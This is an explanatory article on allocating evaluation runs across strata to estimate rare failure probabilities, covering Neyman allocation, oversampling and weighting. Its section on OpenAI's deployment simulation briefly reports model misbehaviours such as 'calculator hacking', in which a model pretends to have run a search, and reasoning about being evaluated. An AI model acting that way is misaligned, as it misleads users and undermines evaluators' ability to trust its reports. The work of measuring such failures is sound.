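# Allocating evaluation samples across strata to estimate rare failure probabilities

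## Strata, weights and the number of samples a rare failure needs

Stratified sampling estimates an average over a population by dividing the population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, sampling each group separately, and combining the results, weighting each by the size of its stratum. Pollsters use it to estimate a vote, and people who test circuits or language models can use it to estimate how often a system fails. Because the total number of samples is limited, the investigator has to decide how many to take from each stratum. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on evaluating machine-learning models, frames the design question as where to collect verdicts on a model's outputs, as well as how many.

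How samples are allocated across strata matters only moderately when failures are common, but it can determine whether the budget yields a usable estimate when they are rare. Nearly every run then ends without a failure and gives the evaluator very little information.

### The stratified estimator and its variance

A run is one test: the evaluator draws an input at random, gives it to the system and judges the outcome by a fixed criterion. A failure is an outcome that the criterion counts as bad. Every possible input belongs to exactly one stratum. The weight of stratum $h$, written $w_h$, is the share of real use that falls in it. The weights sum to 1, and the evaluator knows them in advance, for instance from logs of past use. The failure probability $p_h$ is the chance that one run in stratum $h$ fails. It covers both the luck of which input comes up and the luck of how the system responds,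 provided that each run uses a fresh input (repeated responses to one prompt need separate treatment). The overall failure probability is then

$$P = \sum_h w_h\, p_h .$$

Suppose the evaluator gives stratum $h$ a number of runs $n_h$, out of a total of $n$, and sees $k_h$ failures there. The set of numbers $n_h$ is the allocation. The stratified estimator takes the observed failure rate in each stratum and weights it:

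$$\hat P = \sum_h w_h\, \frac{k_h}{n_h} .$$

Botev and Ridder, in *Variance Reduction*, a short survey of simulation methods, note that this estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole exercise equals $P$. This is because $k_h/n_h$ equals $p_h$ on average, whatever the size of $n_h$. An evaluator can therefore give a small stratum far more runs than it would get in real use, and the weights correct for the difference. This holds for any allocation fixed before the runs begin, as long as every stratum gets at least one run. Rules that reallocate runs in response to early results need more care.

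For the variance, start with a single run in stratum $h$. It is a coin toss that comes up "failure" with probability $p_h$, so its variance is $p_h(1-p_h)$. The average of $n_h$ independent runs has variance $p_h(1-p_h)/n_h$. Multiplying that average by the constant $w_h$ multiplies its variance by $w_h^2$, and since runs in different strata are independent, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \sum_h \frac{w_h^2\, p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h} .$$

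The standard error is the square root of this sum. The evaluator controls only the denominators, and for a fixed total number of samples, the sum is smallest when each $n_h$ is proportional to $w_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, a rule called Neyman allocation.

### Relative error and the cost of plain sampling

Relative error, the standard error divided by the true value, is the sensible measure of precision for rare failures. A standard error of 0.0001 is excellent for a failure probability of 0.1 but close to useless for one of 0.0001, where the relative error is 100%.

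Consider plain random sampling, in which the evaluator draws $n$ inputs at their natural frequencies and ignores the strata. The estimate is the fraction of runs that fail, and its variance is $P(1-P)/n$. Dividing the standard error by $P$ gives

$$\text{RE} = \sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}} .$$

*Methods of Monte Carlo Simulation*, an introduction to estimation by random sampling, fixes the relative error at a chosen value $\varepsilon$ and solves for the number of runs:

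$$n = \frac{1-P}{\varepsilon^2 P} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 P} .$$

A relative error of 10% ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) requires about $100/P$ runs. Since $n$ runs produce $nP$ failures on average, this means about 100 expected failures, however small $P$ is. With four expected failures the relative error is 50%, and with one it is 100%.

A relative standard error of 10% is a modest standard. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, it will still miss the true value by more than 10% about a third of the time. An evaluator who wants to be within 10% with 95% confidence needs about $384/P$ runs. Without the normal approximation, the evaluator can use Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but requires more runs. At $100/P$ runs it bounds the chance of a 10% miss only by 1, which is uninformative, and lowering that bound to 5% takes $2{,}000/P$ runs.

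The number of samples needed grows as $1/P$, so plain sampling soon becomes impractical. In *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design*, Jonsson and Lelong (2021) describe a manufacturer that makes a million memory circuits of a million cells each and tolerates 100 defective cells in the whole production. Each cell may then fail with probability at most $10^{-10}$. Estimating a probability that small to within 10% by plain sampling would take $10^{12}$ simulations.

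### A four-category example

The table describes an invented system whose inputs fall into four categories. Category A is ordinary use, which makes up 90% of inputs, and the system almost never fails there. Category D makes up only 0.1% of inputs, but the system fails on 10% of them. The last two columns show what happens if the evaluator uses plain sampling until the relative error falls to 10%.

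| Category | Weight $w_h$ | Failure probability $p_h$ | Contribution $w_h p_h$ | Share of $P$ | Expected runs | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 4.3% | 432,600 | 4.3 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 4.3% | 43,260 | 4.3 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.00009 | 43.3% | 4,326 | 43.3 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 48.1% | 481 | 48.1 |
| All | 1 | | 0.000208 | 100% | about 480,700 | 100 |

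The overall failure probability is 0.000208, or one failure in about 4,800 runs. Categories C and D make up 1% of use but 91% of failures. Plain sampling needs about 480,000 runs for 10% relative error. About 433,000 of those runs fall in category A, where they produce only about four of the roughly 100 expected failures.

Few evaluators can pay for that many runs. With 10,000 runs, plain sampling produces two failures on average and none 12% of the time. Its estimate has a relative error of 69%.

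Stratifying barely helps under proportional allocation, where each stratum's share of the runs equals its weight. D then gets 10 of the 10,000 runs. Botev and Ridder show that the variance with this allocation is never higher than under plain sampling, because the number of runs in each stratum is fixed instead of random. But in this example that randomness accounts for only 5% of the variance, so the relative error falls from 69.3% to 67.5%. Splitting the 10,000 runs equally, with 2,500 in each stratum, lowers it to 30%. The risk is that a single failure among the 2,500 runs in A would add 0.9/2,500, or 0.00036, to the estimate, which is more than $P$ itself.

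The equal split also shows why the estimate needs the weights. About 275 of its 10,000 runs would fail, and taking 2.75% as the failure rate would overstate $P$ by a factor of 132. Leaving out D because it accounts for so little use would also bias the estimate, which would then centre on 0.000108, about half the true value.

Stratification helps only if the strata separate risky inputs from safe ones. If all four categories in the example had the same failure rate, dividing them would gain nothing. Jonsson and Lelong list the need for good prior knowledge of the input space as a drawback of stratification, and *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) raises a similar problem with strata that don't match a model's actual errors well. The example favors stratification because its categories differ in failure probability by a factor of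 10,000.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues draw user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from fabricated facts to extremist content, and the forecast is the fraction of replies it flags.

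This is plain sampling at natural frequencies. The sample resembles real use, so the evaluators need no weights. It also looks real to the model. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real traffic, it classed 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all of the conventional evaluations. The forecasts are good for fairly common misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's own summary, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5.

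A plain sample estimates rarer failures less precisely. Williams and colleagues used about 200,000 conversations from each of three earlier deployments and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4's deployment. In GPT-5.4's real traffic, fabricated facts appeared in 322 of every 100,000 replies, and explicit reasoning about being in an evaluation appeared in 2.2. By the formula above, a plain sample of 200,000 estimates the first rate with a relative error of 4% and the second with a relative error of 48%. OpenAI puts the method's lower limit at one in 200,000 messages, the rate at which a sample of 200,000 contains one case on average.

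Reliably detecting a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case. For their audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic, Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new type that appeared at least 10 times, and they accepted a 5% risk of missing any of up to ten new types. To reach 10 cases that reliably, a type must occur about 20 times on average, a rate of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, in 700,000 conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran the same kind of simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. In a sample of that size, a behaviour needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing even once.

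The worst failures may be far rarer than this. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one, and estimating the rate to within 10% would take a billion. For future versions, they suggest stratified sampling, which draws more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely and then corrects for the skew. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) give the same difficulty in measuring rare failures as the reason for their own rare-event method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

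OpenAI still uses simulations of this kind. Its *Safety overview* (September 2026) for the GPT-6 Astra model reports one on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. With 54,000 tasks, plain sampling reaches 10% relative error only for behaviours that occur in at least about one in 540 tasks.

Better allocation of samples reduces only sampling error, and some of the error in these forecasts had other causes. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that size in samples this large, and Williams and colleagues attribute it mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the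 real one. They also warn that patterns of use change over time, which makes the weights in a stratified design go out of date.

### Different targets, different allocations

So far the evaluator has wanted to know $P$. Often the real question is a different one, and the best allocation changes with it. The main possibilities are these:

- The overall failure probability, with as small an error as possible. In the example C and D deserve far more than their natural share, but A's large weight magnifies any failure there, so the evaluator cannot starve it.
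- An upper limit on that probability. Someone deciding on a release may only need to know that $P$ is below some threshold, perhaps after tests that turned up no failures at all. A short clean record in a heavily used category leaves a lot of room for failures that nobody has seen.
- An extreme quantile of severity. Where outcomes can be more or less bad, the evaluator may ask how bad the worst 1 in 10,000 are. Runs are then most useful in the strata that produce outcomes near that level.
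- The tail beyond the data, meaning outcomes worse than any in the sample. The evaluator has to extrapolate, and a stratum that contributes little at ordinary levels of severity can dominate at extreme ones.
- The discovery of failures, so that developers can fix them. A run in D finds a failure one time in ten and a run in A one time in 100,000, so an evaluator who simply wanted as many failures as possible would put every run into D and learn nothing about the other 99.9% of use. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) separates this aim from estimation: its method ranks the prompts that deserve further runs without first estimating how likely each one is to fail.

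## Neyman allocation when the outcome is a rare failure

Neyman allocation chooses the sample sizes $n_h$ that minimise the variance of the estimate for a fixed total $\sum_h n_h = n$. The variance is $\sum_h w_h^2\sigma_h^2/n_h$, where $\sigma_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$ is the standard deviation of a single run in stratum $h$. The problem is easiest to solve by letting the $n_h$ be fractional and rounding them afterwards.

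### Deriving the rule

Ji and Wang (2021), in *Aerodynamic Risk Assessment using Parametric, Three-Dimensional Unstructured, High-Fidelity CFD and Adaptive Sampling*, work through this problem for a rare event in aircraft design, the chance that an aircraft's lift coefficient exceeds a critical value. They use a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for minimising under a constraint. They add the constraint to the variance, multiplied by an unknown number $\lambda$:

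$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}+\lambda\Big(\sum_h n_h-n\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $n_h$ to zero gives

$$\frac{w_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h^2}=\lambda .$$

The left-hand side is roughly the amount that one more run in stratum $h$ would take off the variance. At the optimum this amount is the same in every stratum, since otherwise the evaluator could gain by moving a run from one stratum to another. Taking square roots gives $n_h = w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and because the runs have to add up to $n$,

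$$n_h = n\,\frac{w_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_j w_j\,\sigma_j}.$$

A zero derivative doesn't by itself prove that this is the minimum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the two sums of squares, does:

$$\Big(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h\Big)^2=\Big(\sum_h \frac{w_h\sigma_h}{\sqrt{n_h}}\cdot\sqrt{n_h}\Big)^2\le\Big(\sum_h\frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}\Big)\Big(\sum_h n_h\Big)=n\operatorname{Var}(\hat P).$$

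No allocation has a variance below $(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h)^2/n$, and only Neyman allocation reaches it. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) applies the same inequality to single prompts instead of strata. The optimal probability of labelling a prompt is then proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome. The paper also shows that this design is optimal only for the variance. For a sequential decision about a model update, it can too rarely label the prompts that delay the decision.

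Under proportional allocation the variance is $\sum_h w_h\sigma_h^2/n$. Subtracting the minimum leaves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h(\sigma_h-\bar\sigma)^2,\qquad \bar\sigma=\sum_h w_h\sigma_h ,$$

which is the spread of the standard deviations around their weighted average. Neyman allocation therefore gains nothing over proportional allocation if all strata are equally variable, however much they differ in size. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) states this condition and its counterpart for an equal split, which is optimal only if weight times standard deviation is the same in every stratum.

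### Neyman's paper and an earlier one

The rule is named after Jerzy Neyman, who presented it to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934 in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. The paper mainly addresses a dispute over whether to select samples purposively or at random. In purposive selection, the investigator picks groups whose averages match known population averages, as Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani did when they kept 29 of Italy's 214 districts from the 1921 census. Neyman argued for random sampling within strata, and spent only a few pages on how many units to take from each stratum.

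Neyman didn't use a Lagrange multiplier. He rearranged the variance so that only one term depended on the allocation. For an unlimited supply of runs his result becomes

$$\sum_h\frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{n_h}=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_h w_h\sigma_h\Big)^2+\sum_h n_h\Big(\frac{w_h\sigma_h}{n_h}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w_j\sigma_j\Big)^2 .$$

The last sum can't be negative, and it vanishes when $n_h$ is proportional to $w_h\sigma_h$.

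Neyman was discussing a survey of the Polish working class, in which the proportion of workers varied widely from district to district. He advised against skipping strata with a low proportion of workers as a general practice, because a large stratum of this kind may contain as many workers as a small one where they are common. He also warned that a wrong adjustment to the allocation can give worse results than proportional sampling. If nobody could foresee a survey's questions, he thought proportional allocation was the best anyone could advise.

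The Russian statistician Alexander Tchouproff (also spelled Tschuprow) had published the optimal allocation in 1923. Fienberg and Tanur (1995), in *Reconsidering Neyman on Experimentation and Sampling*, note that Neyman's 1934 paper doesn't cite him, which they charitably attribute to an oversight. In 1927, Major Greenwood and Leon Isserlis had accused Neyman of ignoring Tchouproff's work on a different result, but Isserlis missed the new omission when he took part in the discussion of the 1934 paper. Fienberg and Tanur suggest that the rule bears Neyman's name because Tchouproff's papers were abstract and far from application, whereas Neyman gave survey-takers a procedure they could follow.

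### The square-root rule

For a rare failure, $1-p_h$ is close to 1, so $\sigma_h$ is close to $\sqrt{p_h}$. Even at a failure probability of 10% the approximation is only 5% too high. The optimal share of the runs is then proportional to

$$w_h\sqrt{p_h}.$$

If one stratum fails 100 times as often as another of the same size, it should get 10 times as many runs. If the first stratum is also a tenth of the size of the second, the two should get the same number.

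Two simpler rules look reasonable. An evaluator could follow use and set $n_h = n w_h$, or could follow the failures and give each stratum a share of the runs equal to its share of $P$, so that $n_h = n w_h p_h/P$. Neither does much better than ignoring the strata. Putting the proportional allocation into the variance formula gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_h w_h\,p_h(1-p_h)=\frac{1}{n}\Big(P-\sum_h w_h p_h^2\Big).$$

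With allocation by failures, the $w_h p_h$ in the denominator cancels most of the numerator:

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2\,p_h(1-p_h)}{n\,w_h p_h/P}=\frac{P}{n}\sum_h w_h(1-p_h)=\frac{P(1-P)}{n}.$$

This is exactly the variance of plain sampling. Proportional allocation has a slightly lower variance, but the part it removes, $\sum_h w_h p_h^2$, is at most $P$ times the largest failure probability in any stratum. If no stratum fails more than 1% of the time, proportional allocation can't lower the variance by more than 1%. The variance is about $P/n$ under both rules.

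The optimum lies between them, in a precise sense. The geometric mean of $w_h$ and $w_h p_h$ is $w_h\sqrt{p_h}$. More generally, consider shares proportional to $w_h p_h^t$, where $t=0$ means following use and $t=1$ means following failures. For small failure probabilities,

$$n\operatorname{Var}(\hat P)\approx\Big(\sum_h w_h p_h^{\,t}\Big)\Big(\sum_h w_h p_h^{\,1-t}\Big).$$

The product is symmetric about $t=1/2$ because swapping $t$ and $1-t$ leaves it unchanged. The logarithm of each factor is convex in $t$, so the product falls up to $t=1/2$ and rises after it. An evaluator who knows that C fails 1,000 times as often as A should therefore raise C's sampling rate relative to A's by a factor of about 32, not 1,000.

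### The four categories

The table applies these rules to the example's four categories. The relative error is for 10,000 runs, and the last column gives the number of runs needed to reduce it to 10%.

| Allocation | A | B | C | D | $n$ × variance | Relative error | Runs for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.000208 | 69.3% | 480,700 |
| Proportional | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.000197 | 67.5% | 455,600 |
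| By share of failures | 4.3% | 4.3% | 43.3% | 48.1% | 0.000208 | 69.3% | 480,700 |
| Equal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.000039 | 30.1% | 90,600 |
| Neyman | 57.6% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 6.1% | 0.000024 | 23.8% | 56,400 |

(For plain sampling the shares are averages, because chance decides how many inputs fall in each category.)

Neyman allocation cuts the variance to less than an eighth of its value under plain sampling. It gives A more runs than the other three categories together, even though the system almost never fails there and A accounts for only 4% of failures, because the variance depends on the square of each category's weight. For example, A and B contribute equally to $P$, but A is ten times larger and has a tenth of the failure rate. With equal numbers of runs, each failure found in A would move the estimate ten times as far as one found in B, and A's contribution would have ten times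 the variance. The optimal numbers of runs differ by the square root of ten, so A gets about 3.2 times as many as B. By the same calculation, A gets 9.5 times as many runs as D, although D produces 11 times as many failures in use.

Under Neyman allocation, each category's share of the remaining variance equals its share of the runs. Category A, which rarely fails, therefore accounts for 58% of the variance in the estimate of $P$, even with the best possible design.

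Equal allocation does well here because the riskier categories are also the smaller ones. From A to D the weight falls by a factor of 900 while the standard deviation rises by a factor of 95. The product of the two varies by less than a factor of 10, so equal shares are never very far from the optimal ones. This result is specific to the example. If all four categories failed at the same low rate, equal allocation would have 3.3 times the variance of plain sampling, because A would get too few runs for no benefit. Proportional allocation never has higher variance than plain sampling, which matters more when the evaluator has no idea where the failures are.

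An equal split can also be right when errors on rare cases are given more weight. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) examines which rows of stock-market data to keep when training a model to forecast the start of explosive price episodes. Such models usually weight each error on a positive case by the ratio of negatives to positives. This weight offsets the rarity of positives, so if the unweighted losses are equally variable in both classes, the best sample is half positive and half negative. Proportional sampling would then have 68 times the variance of an equal split when 0.37% of rows are positive, and 18 times when 1.43% are. In the experiments, balanced samples outperformed proportional ones, but the advantage didn't vary with the event rate as the theory predicted.

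Neyman allocation helps much less when failures are common. The standard deviation of a run is 0.5 at a failure probability of 50% and still 0.3 at 10%, so it seldom differs much between strata. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) estimates a language model's performance on MMLU-Redux, a benchmark of exam questions. The mean squared error was about 91% of that of uniform sampling with either equal or proportional allocation, and about 84% with an approximation to Neyman allocation. In the four-category example, the corresponding figure for Neyman allocation is 12%.

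### Unequal costs and whole numbers

Runs don't always cost the same. One category may consist of short questions that a program can mark, another of long tasks that an expert has to read through. Let $c_h$ be the cost of a run in stratum $h$ and $C$ the budget. The evaluator now minimises the variance subject to $\sum_h c_h n_h = C$, and the same steps as before lead to

$$n_h = C\,\frac{w_h\sigma_h/\sqrt{c_h}}{\sum_j w_j\sigma_j\sqrt{c_j}},$$

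the form given by Wright (2019), in *Direct Proof of Exact Sample Allocation Optimality with Cost Constraints*. A stratum whose runs cost four times as much gets half as many relative to the others, but the evaluator spends twice as much on it. Suppose that a run in D costs 100 times as much as any other run, and that the budget would pay for 10,000 of the cheap ones. D then gets 39 runs instead of 607, and those 39 runs use up 39% of the money. The relative error rises from 24% to 37%.

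The formula almost never yields whole numbers. With 10,000 runs at equal cost, the four categories should get 5,759.48, 1,821.23, 1,812.19 and 607.11, which round to a total of 9,999. The missing run hardly matters in a sample this large, but rounding can matter more in small samples. *allocation* (Raim, 2025), a guide to the software package of that name, gives an example with ten samples and three strata. The formula gives 4.70, 3.66 and 1.64, which round to a total of eleven.

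Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, avoids rounding altogether. The method starts with one run in each stratum and then adds runs one at a time, always where the next one lowers the variance most. For runs drawn from an unlimited supply, going from $m-1$ to $m$ runs in stratum $h$ lowers it by

$$w_h^2\sigma_h^2\Big(\frac{1}{m-1}-\frac{1}{m}\Big)=\frac{w_h^2\sigma_h^2}{m(m-1)}.$$

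These reductions shrink with each run added to a stratum, so always taking the largest one available produces the best whole-number allocation. In the ten-sample example, that allocation is 4, 4 and 2. In the four-category example, the leftover run goes to A, for a total of 5,760. The evaluator can also set a minimum number of runs for each stratum in advance, and Wright notes that an unbiased estimate of the variance needs at least two in every stratum. Dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states has the same mathematical form.

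With unequal costs, rounding can push an allocation over budget. Wright's 2019 report gives an example in which the rounded allocation costs \$56 out of a budget of \$55. It recommends a plan from Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, which ranks runs by how much each reduces the variance per dollar and does the highest-ranked first. Whenever the evaluator stops, no other allocation that costs the same or less has a lower variance. This is useful if the evaluation may be cut short, but the plan can leave part of the budget unspent. In the \$55 example it stops at \$47, and a different allocation that spends the whole budget has a variance 15% lower.

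### The cost of a wrong allocation

An evaluator can't hit the optimal shares exactly, because they depend on failure probabilities that are unknown. Let $f_h^*$ be the optimal share of stratum $h$ and $f_h$ the share that the evaluator actually uses. By the definition of the optimum, $w_h\sigma_h$ equals $f_h^*$ times $\sum_j w_j\sigma_j$. Putting this into the variance formula with $n_h = n f_h$ gives

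$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f^*)}=\sum_h\frac{(f_h^*)^2}{f_h}=1+\sum_h\frac{(f_h-f_h^*)^2}{f_h}.$$

*Stratification Issues in Estimating Value-at-Risk* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and Shahabuddin, 1999) uses the first of these expressions to compare ways of simulating rare, large losses on a portfolio. In the second expression, the error in each stratum's share is squared, so an error of a few percentage points in a large share hardly changes the sum. But $f_h$ is also in the denominator, so a stratum's term grows without limit as its share approaches zero.

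In the four-category example, suppose the evaluator gives one category the wrong share of the runs and divides the rest among the other three in the best proportions. The table shows the resulting variance as a multiple of its minimum.

| Share of runs given to the category | If the category is A (optimum 57.6%) | If the category is D (optimum 6.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 332 | 4.57 |
| 1% | 33.4 | 1.26 |
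| 10% | 3.52 | 1.02 |
| 25% | 1.57 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 1.02 | 1.77 |
| 70% | 1.07 | 2.95 |
| 90% | 2.17 | 8.83 |

The variance changes little near the optimum. Giving A any share of the runs between 45% and 70% raises the variance by less than 8%. The variance rises steeply when a category gets only a small fraction of the runs it needs. Giving D its natural share of 0.1% multiplies the variance by 4.6, while giving it four times its optimal share adds only 18%.

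The same formula explains why allocating runs by use is about as bad as allocating them by failures. Proportional allocation gives 8.1 times the minimum variance, and 7.3 of that comes from the risky categories, C and D, which get too few runs. Allocation by failures gives 8.5 times the minimum, and 7.7 of that comes from the safe category, A, which gets too few runs.

A compromise between proportional and Neyman allocation avoids most of the increase in variance. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, a paper on survey design, studies allocations on the straight line between the two. The variance keeps rising along that line from Neyman to proportional, but at an uneven rate. In the example, moving a quarter of the way raises the variance 3% above the minimum, and moving halfway raises it 16%. At nine tenths of the way the variance is 2.5 times the minimum, and at proportional allocation it is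 8.1 times.

For an equal split among $H$ strata, the penalty is $H\sum_h (f_h^*)^2$. This can't exceed $H$, because the shares $f_h^*$ add up to 1 and so their squares add up to at most 1. With four strata, equal allocation never has more than four times the minimum variance, whatever the failure probabilities. With many strata, the limit allows a much larger penalty. Glasserman and colleagues divided their simulated losses into 40 strata, after skewing the simulation towards large losses. Splitting the runs equally gave between 3.6 and 15 times the minimum variance, depending on the portfolio and the size of the loss.

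The penalty can also be stated in terms of a wrong guess about a failure probability. If the evaluator's figure for one stratum's standard deviation is off by a factor $r$ and the others are right, the variance rises by the factor

$$1+f_h^*(1-f_h^*)\Big(r+\frac{1}{r}-2\Big).$$

A guess that is too high increases the variance as much as one that is too low by the same factor. Since the standard deviation scales with the square root of the failure probability, a tenfold error in $p_h$ makes $r$ only about 3.2. For A, a tenfold error in either direction adds 36% to the variance, and a hundredfold error triples it. For D, a guess of 1% instead of 10% adds about 8%. An evaluator who knows the failure probabilities to within a factor of ten can get most of the benefit of Neyman allocation.

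Spreading part of the budget evenly protects against worse errors in the estimated shares. Glasserman and colleagues divide 80% of the runs by their estimated shares and the other 20% equally. If the estimated shares are right, every stratum still gets at least 80% of its optimal number of runs, so the variance rises by at most 25%. In the four-category example it rises by 2.5%.

### When the data can't show the optimal share

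All of these calculations assume that the evaluator has at least a rough idea of each $p_h$. The runs themselves, which are the obvious source for an estimate, contain almost no information about $p_h$ for the categories that matter most.

With 10,000 runs and the optimal allocation, A gets about 5,760 runs and produces 0.06 failures on average. In 94% of such evaluations it produces none. The observed failure rate and standard deviation in A are then both zero, so Neyman's formula would give A no runs. If A fails once, its observed rate is one in 5,760, which is 17 times the true rate. With the other categories at their true values, the formula would then give A 85% of the runs. More failures would raise that share further, so no result leads to an allocation near the optimal 58%. The evaluator would need about a million runs in A, 100 times the whole budget, to expect ten failures there.

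Category B has a milder version of the problem, with 1,821 runs and 0.18 expected failures. About 79% of the time, no run in A or B fails, so the two categories add nothing to the standard error calculated from the data. If C and D then fail about as often as expected, that standard error is half the true one.

Jonsson and Lelong note that the optimal formula is hard to use because the standard deviations are usually unknown. None of Ji and Wang's 100 preliminary simulations exceeded the critical lift, so the observed failure rate was zero in every stratum. They therefore fitted a linear model to the simulated lift values and calculated each stratum's failure probability from an assumed distribution of the model's errors. For the stratum with the lowest predicted lift, which held 86% of all cases, they assumed a probability of exactly zero and ran none of the 99 additional simulations there.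 That assumption may well be correct for a wing, where physics rules out large surprises far from the threshold. An evaluator who assumed the same for category A would leave 90% of use untested. Methods that estimate the standard deviations during sampling, such as *TS-Neyman*, also need a rule for how many runs to give a stratum where no failure has yet been observed.

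## The gains and costs of oversampling rare categories

An evaluator oversamples a stratum by giving it a larger share of the runs than its weight, then weighting the results to correct for the difference. In the four-category example, proportional allocation gives D 10 of 10,000 runs, and Neyman allocation gives it 607, about 61 times as many. C gets 20 times as many and B gets twice as many. The extra runs come from A, which drops from 9,000 to 5,760.

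Oversampling C and D is worthwhile here. The evaluator can expect 61 failures in D instead of one, and 18 in C instead of 0.9. The variance from C and D together falls by a factor of 30, while the variance from A rises by only 56%.

### Three reasons to oversample

Neyman allocation suits an evaluator who only wants the overall failure probability. Evaluators also oversample to get a usable estimate for a rare category or to compare categories, and these aims call for different allocations.

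The relative error of D's estimated failure rate is $\sqrt{(1-p_D)/(n_D p_D)}$, which comes to $3/\sqrt{n_D}$. With 10 runs, the error is 95%, and there is a 35% chance of seeing no failures at all. It falls to 12% with 607 runs and 10% with 900. If this error were the only concern, every run would go to D.

The best split of runs for comparing C and D depends on whether the evaluator reports the difference between their failure rates or the ratio. For the difference, the runs should be proportional to the standard deviations, so D gets 75% of them. For the ratio, relative errors matter, so the runs should be proportional to $\sqrt{(1-p_h)/p_h}$, and C gets 77%.

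An evaluator who has to report on every category may want equal precision in all of them. The allocation that achieves this again depends on whether precision is measured by absolute or relative error. Equal standard errors require $n_h$ proportional to $p_h(1-p_h)$, which puts 90% of the runs in D, while equal relative errors require $n_h$ proportional to $(1-p_h)/p_h$, which puts 91% in A.

| Aim | A | B | C | D |
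|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall failure probability (Neyman) | 57.6% | 18.2% | 18.1% | 6.1% |
| D's own failure rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Difference between C and D | 0 | 0 | 24.9% | 75.1% |
| Ratio of C to D | 0 | 0 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| Equal standard error in every category | 0.01% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 90.0% |
| Equal relative error in every category | 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The allocation in the last row is impractical. With 10,000 runs, category D would get less than one run, and the relative error would be about 330% in every category. Reducing it to 10% would take 11 million runs, 10 million of them in category A.

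Most evaluators want both an overall figure and figures for some categories. Kalton (2009), in *Methods for oversampling rare subpopulations in social surveys*, calls the extent of oversampling the main issue in this situation, provided that the investigator can tell in advance who belongs to which group. If the evaluator in the example wants a relative error of 10% in D and 20% in C, those categories need 900 and 2,475 runs. Dividing the other 6,625 between A and B in the best proportions gives an overall variance only 4% above the minimum. A relative error of 10% in C, however, would take 9,900 runs and leave 100 for the other three categories.

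### Weighting and the design effect

Inverse-probability weighting corrects for oversampling by weighting each observation in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. A run in stratum $h$ gets the weight $w_h/(n_h/n)$, the stratum's natural share divided by its share of the sample. Under Neyman allocation, the weight is 1.56 for a run in A, 0.49 in B, 0.050 in C and 0.016 in D. The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by $n$. This is the stratified estimator written as a sum over runs, and the same method works when each input has its own selection probability. Survey statisticians call the general form the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

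Unequal weights can make an estimate more or less precise. The usual measure of this is the design effect, a term the survey statistician Leslie Kish coined in 1965. It is the estimate's variance under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same sample size. For the overall failure probability, Neyman allocation has a design effect of 0.117, so 10,000 runs give the same precision as about 85,000 runs under simple random sampling.

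The same 10,000 runs are worth less for other purposes. Suppose the evaluator also uses them to estimate the average length of the system's replies, and that length has the same average and spread in every category. The design effect is then

$$\sum_h \frac{w_h^2}{n_h/n}=1.45,$$

which is one plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights, a formula also due to Kish. The 10,000 runs are now worth only about 6,900.

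Oversampling can increase the variance of the failure estimate when it rests on a false belief about risk. If all four categories failed at the same rate, the Neyman shares from the example would raise the variance by 45% over plain sampling. Variance can also rise when failures are concentrated in the category that gives up runs. If A failed once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 100,000, it would account for 82% of all failures, and the same allocation would have a variance 29% higher than plain sampling.

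### What surveys of rare populations found

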